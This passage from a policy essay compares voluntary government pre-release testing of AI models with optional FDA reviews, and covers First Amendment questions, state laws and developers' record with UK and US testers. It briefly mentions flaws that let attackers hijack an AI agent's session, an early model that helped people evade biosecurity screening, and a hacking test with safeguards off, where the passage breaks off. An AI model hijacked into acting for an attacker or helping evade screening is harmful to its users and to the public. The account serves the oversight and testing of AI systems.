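Developers have little reason to sue, since they want good relations with the government. A customer could sue, but would have to prove that officials caused the delay, rather than the company changing its mind. The Supreme Court rejected a similar claim about social media moderation in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), partly because the plaintiffs could not show that officials had caused the platforms' decisions. Even a plaintiff who wins the argument may not get damages. In 2025 an appeals court gave Vullo immunity because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

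The law professor Lars Noah described a broader version of the problem in *Administrative Arm-Twisting in the Shadow of Congressional Delegations of Authority* (1997). An agency engages in "arm-twisting" when it threatens a penalty, or withholds a benefit, to get a company to agree to something the agency could not order. The FDA, one of his main examples, has generally lacked the power to order a drug recall, but companies usually recall a drug when the agency asks, because it can seize the product, issue a damaging press release or be slow to approve the company's next drug.

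Noah's account fits AI review well because it doesn't depend on speech. He was troubled that agencies could avoid the limits Congress had set, and that courts rarely found out because the companies gave in. This kind of pressure can still help the public. A recall by agreement gets a dangerous drug off the shelves faster than a lawsuit would, and a developer that quietly delays a dangerous model for two weeks may prevent harm. But nobody outside the agency and the company can check whether the danger was real.

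### Is releasing a model speech?

*Bantam Books* and *Vullo* protect speech, so they help a developer only if its model, or what the model produces, counts as speech. That question also affects what Congress can require. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which block speech in advance instead of punishing harm afterwards. If releasing a model is speech, a rule requiring developers to wait for permission looks like a prior restraint.

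Courts have treated source code as speech in some cases because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights are different because they work mainly as instructions for a machine, and people don't read those billions of numbers to learn what a developer thinks. A rival article in Lawfare replies that a language model is a model of human expression, and so has a clear claim to be "pure speech" itself. On that view, a restriction would have to pass strict scrutiny, meaning the government must show that it serves a compelling purpose and goes no further than necessary.

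Others focus on the answers that models give. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that an answer is hard to treat as a message from the company, since ChatGPT may say that Paul is the best Beatle even if everyone at OpenAI disagrees. The article still accepts that some AI laws could be unconstitutional. The law professor Peter Salib similarly argues that speech needs a protected speaker. But he counts AI models among the tools that help people speak or listen, such as loudspeakers, which he thinks get weaker First Amendment protection.

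Salib's position seems the most convincing. Weights express very little, but millions of people use models to write and to find things out, and a government that could withhold models at will would have a good deal of power over both. Mark and Scher similarly think that the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, but that restricting a model's publication or the sale of access to it would still be a prior restraint.

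A prior restraint can be lawful. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required a film censorship board to decide within a short fixed time, go to court promptly and prove that the film was unprotected. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme for weights because it is unclear how courts will classify them. The voluntary order doesn't need such safeguards as long as developers are truly free to ignore it. Lutnick's letter had none of them. The FRONTIER Act would come much closer to meeting the *Freedman* requirements, since it provides for deadlines, written findings and quick hearings.

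A restriction based on how well a model can break into computers is also easier to defend than one based on the model's politics. McMullan and Frazier argue that regulating the values in a model's guiding documents raises First Amendment problems. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) argues that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

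Even a law that only required developers to publish information could be challenged under the First Amendment, which also limits when the government can compel speech. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) treats California as an early test case. Laws on financial reports and food labels have long required companies to disclose facts, so a requirement to report test results is more likely to survive a challenge than a requirement to wait for permission.

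### How a voluntary promise becomes binding

A developer can also create legal duties for itself by making public promises. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It requires those with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must describe how they use outside evaluators, but the law does not set the standard it has to meet. If a developer promises in its plan to give government testers each new model before release and does not, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

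The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

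Under both laws, a company that regrets a promise can usually change its plan, as long as it publishes the new version with its reasons. It can also write the plan vaguely from the start. Requiring companies to keep their promises may therefore lead cautious lawyers to remove the most useful ones.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own plan by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI rated as a "high" hacking risk. The group argued that the plan required extra safeguards against the model itself misbehaving before OpenAI could use or release a model with that rating, and that OpenAI had released this one without them.

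OpenAI replied that the wording of its plan was ambiguous. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model had high hacking ability and could also work on its own for long periods, and that it had no evidence that this model could work on its own for that long. It was confident that it had obeyed the law. The Midas Project made another complaint about OpenAI in September 2026.

Much depends on how a developer's plan is worded. In the February dispute, the two sides mostly agreed about what OpenAI had done but disagreed about what a sentence in its plan meant. A private group cannot enforce SB 53 itself, but it can publish its evidence and complain to the attorney general, who decides whether to act.

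The federal government wants to weaken such state laws. In a December 2025 executive order, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge them, and the department announced a task force to do so the next month, according to Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* (2026). LawAI notes that the order also calls on Congress to set a "minimally burdensome national standard". Trump can't repeal a state law by executive order, just as he can't license AI models that way, so SB 53 stands unless a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it.

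### False claims to customers and investors

Older laws against deception apply to AI developers in every state. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. Suppose a developer advertises that the government tested its model, but the developer gave officials only three days with a version that refused every dangerous request. The claim is true, but the commission could find it deceptive if customers would take it to mean a thorough test. The same rule covers a company that signs the Accord, tells customers that independent auditors check its controls, and never hires any.

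Investors have stronger remedies. If a company's prospectus for a public share sale contains an important false statement, buyers can recover their losses without proving that the company meant to deceive them. This gives developers a reason to be frank before they go public. Basu reports that Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its leaked prospectus.

These laws apply much less to silence. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that a company doesn't commit fraud under the main securities rule by staying silent, unless its silence makes something else it said misleading. A developer that stays out of review and never mentions the subject is therefore usually safe. One that takes part half-heartedly and boasts about it is at greater risk, which could discourage developers from volunteering.

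### Does review protect a developer in court?

Even full FDA approval may not protect a drug maker from lawsuits. Diana Levine lost her arm after a clinic injected her with Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan and the drug reached an artery. The FDA had approved the drug's label, which warned of the danger but did not rule out the injection method the clinic used. Wyeth argued that this approval should defeat her claim. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court disagreed, because the company was responsible for its label and could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA.

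A year earlier, the maker of a medical device had won *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a case about a balloon catheter that burst during an operation on Charles Riegel's heart. A 1976 federal law bars states from adding their own safety requirements for devices to the federal ones, and the FDA had given the catheter its most thorough review, which takes an average of 1,200 hours. The Court held that a jury could not demand a safer design than the one the FDA had approved.

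The thoroughness of the review mattered. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had allowed a lawsuit over a pacemaker part that the FDA had cleared because it resembled an older product. The FDA spent about 20 hours on that kind of review and did not assess whether the device itself was safe.

An AI developer that takes part in the American scheme is in a weaker position than any of these companies because it gets neither a legal shield nor a finding that its model is safe. A jury could give it some credit for taking part but still find it careless. *Wyeth* also suggests that a developer remains responsible for what it learns after the review. If it can add a safeguard without permission, it will have trouble blaming the government for failing to add one.

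Congress could offer reviewed models the protection from lawsuits that approved medical devices have, which would give developers a strong reason to volunteer. But this would be a bad policy under the present test, in which officials spend up to 30 days measuring how good a model is at hacking. If a hacker used a reviewed model to steal a hospital's records, the hospital would lose its claim against the developer.

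## What happened when review of foods, tests and medicines was optional

Protection from lawsuits is only one thing that might persuade a company to accept an optional review. The FDA runs several such reviews under American food and drug law, and they offer some evidence about what else persuades companies. Developers of genetically engineered crops have nearly always taken part in their review, while makers of food ingredients have probably skipped theirs more often than not, even though the FDA runs both under the same law.

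### Engineered crops

As the first genetically engineered foods approached the market in 1992, the FDA decided to treat them much like other foods. A developer has to work out whether the substance that a new gene adds to the food, usually a protein, is "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS). If it is, the developer may sell the food without asking the FDA; otherwise, the substance counts as a food additive and needs the agency's approval. Michael Landa, who ran the FDA's food safety centre, told Congress in *Statement of Michael M. Landa, J.D* (Landa, 2014) that the agency had approved only one such substance for people to eat.

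The FDA encourages developers to consult it before they sell food from a new plant variety. A developer usually meets the agency's scientists early on, learns which tests they want, runs them and sends in a summary. The scientists check, for example, whether the food contains a new toxin or allergen or has lost nutrients, and they often ask for more data. When they are satisfied, the FDA publishes the result and sends the developer a letter saying that it has no further questions. The letter isn't an approval, and according to FDA's *Programs on Food from New Plant Varieties*, it reminds developers that they remain legally responsible for the food's safety.

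Landa said that "most developers" consulted. A year later, FDA officials told Congress's auditors that they knew of no engineered product meant for the market that had skipped consultation, according to GAO's *Genetically Engineered Crops*. By then, developers had completed 108 consultations covering more than 150 crop varieties. In *Navigating FDA Pre-Market Meetings* (2025), the American Seed Trade Association puts the total at about 200 and says it believes that "nearly all" engineered food crops have gone through consultation.

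The reported rate is probably close to the true one. Officials can't count products they never heard of, but engineered crops are hard to hide because the Agriculture Department has had to authorise field trials of most of them, and the Environmental Protection Agency registers any that make their own pesticide.

The law gave developers one reason to take part. The FDA can seek the removal of any unsafe food, but its power over additives is a greater threat to a seed company. If a new substance turns out not to be generally recognized as safe (GRAS), it is an unapproved additive, and any food containing it is illegal even if nobody has been hurt. That outcome is much less likely once the FDA has written that it has no questions. Consultation also spares developers the long additive process, and a critic in The Environmental Forum's *Feeding, Fueling, Healing* (2009) wrote that they welcomed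 it for that reason. The critic objected that the FDA had to find a possible danger before it could keep a food off the market, and that the public had to rely on the company's own safety assessment.

Buyers gave developers of engineered crops another reason to consult the FDA. Grain companies mix the harvests of many farms, and GAO notes that drifting pollen or a few kernels left in a railcar can put an engineered crop into a shipment that should not contain it. A buyer may then reject the whole shipment. The American Seed Trade Association tells developers that talking to the FDA can build confidence along the supply chain and have some influence abroad, where the agency is well known.

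Foreign governments also had a lot of influence. In its launch policy, BIO, the biotechnology industry's trade association, encourages companies to get authorisation in the United States, Canada and Japan before selling a new crop, and to consult grain handlers. McMurry-Heath (2021), then head of BIO, told a Senate committee that companies plan launches years ahead around export approvals. When Mexico's regulators stopped answering, companies often delayed their launches in the United States.

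The seed company Syngenta sold an engineered corn to American farmers before China had approved it. China began turning away shipments in 2013, and Syngenta later agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to settle claims from farmers and grain companies. An FDA consultation doesn't prevent that kind of loss, because the missing approval was China's. But a company that wants to export has to produce most of the safety data for foreign regulators anyway, so showing it to the FDA costs little extra.

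In January 2001, the FDA proposed making advance notice compulsory. Cochran (2003) examined the plan in *Premarket Notice on Bioengineered Foods*. The agency never adopted the rule, and consultation is still voluntary in 2026. The main change came in 2024, when the agency introduced a lighter option for gene-edited plants. If the edit is unlikely to raise safety questions, the developer can explain it at a meeting that typically lasts 90 minutes, without producing new data. The seed association warns members to remove confidential information from what they send beforehand, because the FDA has no secure way to receive it for these meetings. It is too early to know how many developers will use this option.

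Nearly all developers of engineered plants take part in the FDA's review, but they don't necessarily find the whole regulatory system easy. A federal commission on biotechnology, NSCEB (2026), still complains of redundant reviews and inconsistent timelines across the three agencies that oversee these plants.

### Food ingredients that companies judge for themselves

The GRAS rule began as an exemption for ingredients such as salt and vinegar. In 1958 Congress required companies to get approval for new food additives, but left out substances that qualified experts generally recognise as safe. A company may decide for itself that its ingredient qualifies. The written standard is fairly strict, because the evidence must show a reasonable certainty of no harm and the key data must be public. But if the company doesn't tell the FDA about the ingredient, the agency may never look at that evidence.

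The FDA has accepted voluntary notices about food ingredients since 1998. The FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, an economic analysis of a rule the agency proposed in 2026, counts 1,309 notices through March 2025. Ingredients the FDA was never told about are much harder to count. A 2011 study, based partly on interviews with the food industry, estimated that there were about 1,000. The FDA uses that figure as its low estimate and assumes 3,000 as its high one.

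| Ingredients never notified | Share notified |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 57% |
| 2,000 (the FDA's main estimate) | 40% |
| 3,000 | 30% |

The share in the middle row is 1,309 divided by 3,309. The figures leave out 1,740 flavourings that an industry panel has judged safe but no FDA regulation authorises. Including them would lower the middle row's share to 26%. The numbers are rough because the high end is an assumption and a notice isn't exactly the same as an ingredient. Even so, the most favourable figure is far below the rate for engineered crops.

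The risk of an unfavorable answer from the FDA is a likelier explanation for the difference than paperwork. The FDA estimates that a notice takes 180 hours to prepare, or about $12,000 at the wage it uses, though a company without good safety data would also have to pay for new studies. Of the 1,215 notices the FDA had finished with, 961 led to a letter saying it had no questions and 23 to a letter saying the evidence was insufficient. In the other 231 cases, the company asked the FDA to stop its evaluation.

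About one notice in five ended without a clean letter, even though the companies were confident enough to send them. A company that withdraws its notice may still sell the ingredient if it remains convinced of its safety, but it has drawn the agency's attention to the ingredient. A company that never sends a notice avoids that risk and can start selling immediately.

According to the analysis, makers of substances that touch food, such as packaging materials, hardly ever send GRAS notices. They prefer a separate FDA programme because it gives them market exclusivity. This suggests that more companies might go through voluntary review if it gave them an advantage over their competitors.

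The FDA admits that it may learn of an unsafe ingredient only after people become ill. In 2022 nearly 400 people reported falling ill after eating a frozen lentil dish, and the company that sold it blamed tara flour, an ingredient made from the seeds of a South American tree. The FDA concluded two years later that tara flour did not qualify as GRAS.

In March 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told the FDA to look into ending the practice, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA proposes mandatory GRAS notifications* (2026). On 10 August 2026 the agency proposed a rule that would make notices compulsory but would not create an approval system. AGG's *Self-GRAS No More?* (2026) explains that companies could keep selling an ingredient before they send the notice and while the FDA reads it.

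The proposed penalty is mild. If a company doesn't notify the FDA about an ingredient, the agency would treat that as one factor in choosing which ingredients to review once they are on the market, according to Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* (2026). That would worry a company only if it expected the FDA to find out about the ingredient, and the FDA proposed the rule because it has trouble finding out about such ingredients. The rule may have more effect through food manufacturers, who could simply ask their suppliers whether they had notified the FDA.

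The public can comment on the FDA's proposed GRAS rule until 9 December 2026. According to Manatt's *FDA Closing the GRAS Loophole?* (2026), companies would not have to comply until about 20 months after the FDA publishes a final rule. AGG expects a serious legal challenge, and Kelley Drye's *FDA's Proposed GRAS Rule* (2026) predicts disputes over whether the FDA has the authority and staff to run the programme. Meanwhile, members of Congress have introduced their own bills, and some states are moving ahead with laws.

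### COVID-19 tests and protection from lawsuits

A laboratory-developed test is one that a single laboratory designs and runs. The FDA had long claimed the power to review these tests but rarely used it. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, however, it expected laboratories to get emergency authorisation for their coronavirus tests.

On 19 August 2020, the Department of Health and Human Services overruled the FDA, one of its agencies, saying the FDA could not require review of laboratory-developed tests without first making a formal rule and taking public comments. Laboratories could still apply for authorisation voluntarily. Ropes & Gray's *HHS Prohibits FDA from Requiring Premarket Review of LDTs* (2020) notes that the department published this large change as a single paragraph on its website, with no press release.

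The main reason to apply was the PREP Act, which protects the makers of authorised emergency products from most lawsuits. A laboratory that skipped the FDA lost that protection, as National Law Review's *EUAs for LDTs no Longer Required* (2020) warned. The protection could be worth a lot, because a faulty test could miss infections in thousands of people. A laboratory that didn't apply still had to follow the general federal rules on laboratory quality.

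But seeking review meant delay, at a time when hospitals wanted tests immediately. In October 2020 the FDA announced that it would temporarily stop reviewing these applications so that its staff could concentrate on other kinds of test. During that pause, laboratories that wanted the legal protection could not get it.

Laboratories that skipped the review did not have to tell the FDA, so there is no good count of them. Without one, this case can't show how much companies will do for immunity. There is better evidence that the review was useful. FDA officials reported that 82 of 125 early applications from laboratories had problems with the test's design or with the evidence that it worked. Some of those problems may have been easy to fix, but a laboratory that never applied would not have heard about them from the FDA.

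The Biden administration withdrew the policy in November 2021, and the FDA again asked laboratories to apply. The agency then wrote a formal rule of the kind the 2020 notice had required, covering laboratory-developed tests in general, and completed it in 2024. A federal judge in Texas struck down the rule in March 2025, ruling that these tests are services, not medical devices. The FDA formally withdrew the rule later that year, so most laboratory-developed tests still reach patients without the agency's review.

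### Right to Try

The Right to Try Act, which President Trump signed on 30 May 2018, came closer to letting drug companies bypass the FDA. It covers people with a life-threatening illness who have run out of approved treatments and can't join a trial. They can ask a company for an unapproved drug without the FDA's permission, though the company can refuse. The drug must have completed a Phase 1 trial and still be in active development, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Expanded Access and Right to Try*.

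Companies have used the Right to Try Act very little. FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* lists 12 drugs for the period from May 2018 to the end of 2022, 4 for 2023 and 5 for 2024. Each drug could have gone to many patients. FDA's *Annual Summary Reporting Requirements Under the Right to Try Act* (2022) requires companies to report how many patients they treated, but the agency's public table leaves that number out.

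Trump has said that the Right to Try law "saved thousands of lives". FactCheck.org asked the White House for evidence and received none (*No Evidence for Trump's Right to Try Claim*, 2026). Jeffrey Singer, who supported the law, acknowledges in the Cato Institute's *Patients Have a Right To Try. Why Can't They Use It?* (2026) that patients have used it only a handful of times a year.

Most companies and doctors kept using an older route called expanded access, in which the FDA must approve each request. From 2019 to 2023 the agency approved 17,806 of 17,964 requests for single patients, or 99%. In earlier years it usually granted emergency requests over the phone and took a median of four days to decide the others. The application form now takes about 45 minutes to fill in. In one survey of 238 cancer doctors, 46% had tried to use expanded access and 14% Right to Try.

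Companies have little reason to avoid a review that is this quick and almost always ends in permission, and some also saw benefits in it. The FDA sees confidential results from many companies' trials, so it may know about a danger that the drug's maker doesn't, and it can ask for changes to the treatment plan. Johnson & Johnson gave this as its reason for wanting the agency involved, and Pfizer also supports FDA oversight. Alison Bateman-House, who studies access to experimental drugs at New York University, says that a company seeking the FDA's approval to sell a drug has little incentive to avoid the agency while the drug is still experimental.

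The law protects companies that take the route without the FDA from most lawsuits over the treatment. It also limits how the agency can use bad results when it later decides whether to approve the drug. Even with these advantages, few companies took this route.

Companies often refuse to supply unapproved drugs, and Right to Try did little about this main obstacle. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, told FactCheck.org that companies are far more likely to refuse than the FDA is. Singer and Bateman-House disagree about the law's merits, but both think it made more people aware of expanded access. Singer also credits the law with pushing the FDA to simplify the form.

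### Optional steps inside drug approval

Companies also have choices within the compulsory system. Before starting a large trial, a drug maker can ask the FDA to agree in writing that the design would support approval. The agency tries to answer within 45 days. It can withdraw its agreement only if an important scientific problem emerges later.

A company may decline because it doesn't want to wait, or because it expects to change the trial as it learns more, which could cancel the agreement. The FDA can also withdraw the agreement. It did so in 2013 with the drug company Amarin, after a trial of its fish-oil medicine Vascepa had met its goals, because new research cast doubt on whether lowering the blood fats measured in the trial would prevent heart attacks.

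In June 2025 the FDA announced national priority vouchers. A company whose drug served certain national goals, such as lower prices or manufacturing in America, could get a decision in one or two months instead of the usual ten or more. It had to submit its manufacturing details and draft label at least 60 days before the rest of the application. Some companies would not be ready in time, and others might decide that a few months of extra sales were not worth a price cut. A company also had to trust that the pilot would last, which seems riskier now that the FDA has reportedly stopped awarding places.

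### What made companies take part

| | Engineered crops | Food ingredients | COVID-19 tests | Right to Try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | Almost all developers | About 40%, on the FDA's main estimate | Unknown | Most companies and doctors who gave access kept to the FDA's route |
| Penalty for staying out | The FDA could treat the food as illegal | The same, if the FDA found out | Loss of legal protection | None |
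| Demand from buyers | Strong, especially for exports | Weaker | Unclear | Doctors mostly preferred FDA oversight |
| Legal protection | None for taking part | None for taking part | For authorised tests | For companies that bypassed the FDA |
| Delay from review | Small, because talks start early in development | None required, since sales can go ahead | Potentially serious in an emergency | A median of about four days |

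The most useful comparison is between engineered crops and food ingredients. The FDA has the same legal power over both, so that power can't explain why nearly all crop developers consult the agency and many ingredient makers don't. Two differences probably matter most. Officials and buyers can see that a new engineered crop exists, but they may not notice a new thickener in a list of ingredients. Grain buyers and foreign governments also ask hard questions about engineered crops. It may help, too, that a few large seed companies deal with the FDA repeatedly, whereas the agency estimates that about 1,000 firms have relied on their own GRAS decisions without notifying it.

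Leading AI developers resemble the seed companies in some of these ways. There are few of them, they deal with the government often, and officials will notice a major release, so openly refusing review is risky. But a developer that quietly decides its model falls below the hacking threshold is more like an ingredient maker that decides its product is GRAS. Officials have an advantage over the FDA here because they can test a model themselves once it is on sale.

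The comparison with crops is much weaker when it comes to buyers. A grain company can look up a finished consultation on the FDA's website, but an AI developer's customers can't see how its model did on a classified test. Foreign markets don't require the American test either. The European Union places duties on the developers of powerful models but doesn't require approval before release. If the government published a list of reviewed models, customers could at least ask why a particular model wasn't on it.

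Delay also affects crop and AI developers differently. A new crop takes years to develop, and its developer is often waiting for foreign regulators anyway, so the FDA's questions may not delay the launch. A 30-day wait matters much more to an AI developer. Expanded access suggests that companies will tolerate a review that takes days, but it gives little evidence of whether they would tolerate one that takes a month or more.

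The evidence on legal protection is mixed. Nobody knows how many laboratories applied for authorisation to get immunity, and drug companies mostly ignored the immunity that Right to Try offered them for bypassing the FDA. The companies cared more about the FDA's opinion of them because they would need its approval later. AI developers have no similar approval to seek. Export controls give officials some power over developers, but only as a threat, whereas drug companies also stand to gain approval from the FDA.

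Expanded access also worked well because the reviewer had something to teach the company. The NSA could likewise teach AI developers if officials shared what they found.

The FDA can remove a food from the market, but nobody can recall an open-weight model. A voluntary scheme that relies on fixing mistakes after release is therefore safer for foods than for those models.

One of the FDA's smaller programmes may be worth copying. Since 2006 it has let crop developers submit a new protein for an early safety check while the plant is in field trials, because pollen or stray seed could carry the protein into food before anyone tries to sell the crop. AI models can also cause harm before release, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. The executive order lets a developer ask about a model still under development, but it ties the government's 30 days to the date trusted partners get the model,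 not the date the developer's own staff start using it.

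## What AI developers did when review was optional

The FDA can take a company's product off the market even if the company skipped an optional review. Britain had no such power over AI models when it began asking developers for early access. In June 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give his government "early or priority access" to their models for safety research. That November he hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where a longer list of companies, including Meta, Amazon and xAI, backed a plan for governments to test powerful models before and after release.

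The plan set no minimum testing time and no penalty. In April 2024 Politico reported that most leading developers had not let Britain's new institute, now UK AISI, test a model before release, though Google DeepMind had given it some access. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that such testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, objected to making companies satisfy a different tester in every country, and said Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

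Anthropic gave UK AISI access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June 2024. Later that year, UK AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. By December 2025, UK AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models, though not all of them before release.

Britain still couldn't require developers to take part, so they probably warmed to government review because the testers were useful. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another known trick could take over the session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one working day. UK AISI had also sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

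The Labour government elected in July 2024 promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. More than two years later, access was still voluntary. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published in October, states that the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements" and wants to help the industry agree on good practice.

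### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and called it its most intelligent model, but published no safety report that day. About three weeks later, it published a six-page model card, a document that describes how a developer built and tested a model. It later published a fuller report, but neither document named a government tester.

A year earlier, Google and 15 other companies had signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. On 29 August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking them, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK. They wrote that the release set "a dangerous precedent". They wanted Google to publish its safety tests when it releases a model, to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to name the outside testers and say when they tested it.

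Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by UK AISI. It then told *Time* magazine that UK AISI had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the March release. Google had earlier said that the model card was missing because the March version was "experimental," and that it would publish the card when the model was generally available.

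Google has a good defence on the narrow point about government testing. The Seoul text asked companies to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments were involved in assessing risks, so a company could keep that promise by disclosing that no government had tested its model. The complaint about late reporting is much stronger. Anyone with a free Google account could use the model within days of its launch, so labelling it "experimental" did not protect the people it might harm.

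The letter had no legal consequences, and Google later signed a testing agreement with CAISI in May 2026. But the dispute exposed a gap that any voluntary scheme could have, since a developer that decides what counts as a release also decides when its promises about releases apply.

### The European Union's optional code

The European Union imposes duties on AI developers and offers them an optional way to meet those duties. Since 2 August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document how they build them and to have a policy for respecting copyright. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce its risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents.

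In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that explains how to meet those duties. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to models with systemic risk. A developer that signs that chapter promises to send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model's risks around the time of release and, in most cases, to let independent outsiders evaluate the model. The code doesn't require a government body to test models before release.

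A company that signed the code could use it to show that it was obeying the Act. The Commission also promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and may take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. A company that didn't sign still had to obey the Act and show by some other means that it was doing so, and could expect more requests for information.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral signed the code. Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not. Joel Kaplan, who had succeeded Clegg, wrote that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and included measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also argued that it would hold back the development of frontier models in Europe, and pointed to an open letter in which dozens of European companies had asked for a delay. Mistral's chief executive had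 signed that letter, but Mistral still signed the code.

Kaplan's objection about scope had some merit, because the code is far more specific than the Act about matters such as outside evaluation. That detail also makes the code useful to a company that wants to know what regulators expect. Meta evidently preferred to argue over the Act's general wording later rather than accept the Commission's detailed reading in advance.

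xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said that other parts of the code would badly damage innovation and that the section on copyright was an overreach. So it accepted the chapter closest to pre-release review and turned down the ones that would have made it explain its training data. It would be wrong to count xAI as a company that avoided safety testing in this case.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to restrict or withdraw one, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta took in about $165 billion in 2024, so 3% would be nearly $5 billion. The Commission doesn't appear to have fined Meta or xAI under these powers, but four months is a short time to build a case. In January 2026 it opened an investigation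 under a different law, on online platforms, into sexualised images made with xAI's Grok.

The coming deadline seems to have influenced companies whether or not they had signed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller safety frameworks as deadlines in the EU and the United States approached. The institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, found that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

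The code has also led to some outside testing. Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, its safety report on those models, says the company uses external evaluators as part of a compliance plan written for the EU code and California's SB 53. Anthropic might have hired them anyway, but a safety team can more easily insist on an outside test when the company's lawyers want one too.

### The main American releases since June 2026

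Within days of the signing of the executive order, OpenAI announced that it would comply with the voluntary American scheme, according to Dent's *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (2026). Five companies had CAISI agreements, and Meta and Amazon were not among them. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) had already claimed in May that every major American frontier developer was taking part in voluntary reviews, which was true only if Meta and Amazon were not major developers.

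An agreement to allow testing also doesn't mean that a model was tested. The table lists what developers, officials and journalists have made public about particular models.

| Release in 2026 | Government testing before release |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June) | The US government and UK AISI tested Fable 5's safeguards |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.6 (limited in June, public in July) | CAISI tested it before the public release |
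| Google: 3.5 Flash Cyber (July) | The US government had the model; what it tested is unknown |
| Anthropic: Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September) | UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1; the details of any US testing are unknown |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra (September) | UK AISI tested its behaviour and how easily people could monitor it |
| Anthropic: Opus 5.5; OpenAI: GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (September) | The White House reportedly wanted US tests first; whether they took place is unclear |
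| Anthropic: Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (November) | UK AISI tested a version of Mythos 5.2 |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | UK AISI tested its hacking ability, possibly after release |
| xAI, Meta and Amazon: all releases since June | No public record |

The three companies in the last row did not necessarily refuse review. xAI has an agreement with CAISI, so officials may have tested its models without announcing it. Meta attended the White House meeting about the framework in August, according to Fortune (2026), but its models may not have been good enough at hacking to qualify. Amazon's own models may have fallen below the threshold too. Google's entry is limited for a company of its size, since it covers one specialised model and not the main Gemini releases.

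It is even harder to find out how long officials had each model. The time is roughly known for GPT-5.6, because CAISI ran further tests during the 13 days between its limited and public releases. For the other models, public accounts mostly name the tester but not the dates.

SecureBio, a private non-profit that works on biological threats, has been more open. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra for OpenAI and published its timetable. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026), it got access on 26 October, sent its first findings four days later and delivered a final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, 22 days after SecureBio got access.

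The testing changed the product. SecureBio found that an early version, running without the separate classifiers that block dangerous requests, rarely refused to help people get around biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused every such request in the test. SecureBio had no power to delay the launch, and apparently did not need it to get this change. A government review could fit into the same three weeks, at least when the developer wants to know the results.

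### What British testers found

UK AISI has been the most open of the government testers, and its work in 2026 gave developers some reasons for both caution and reassurance. One came from a test in which the institute asked Mythos 5, with the model's hacking safeguards switched off, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left the internet connected, as was their standard practice at the time.

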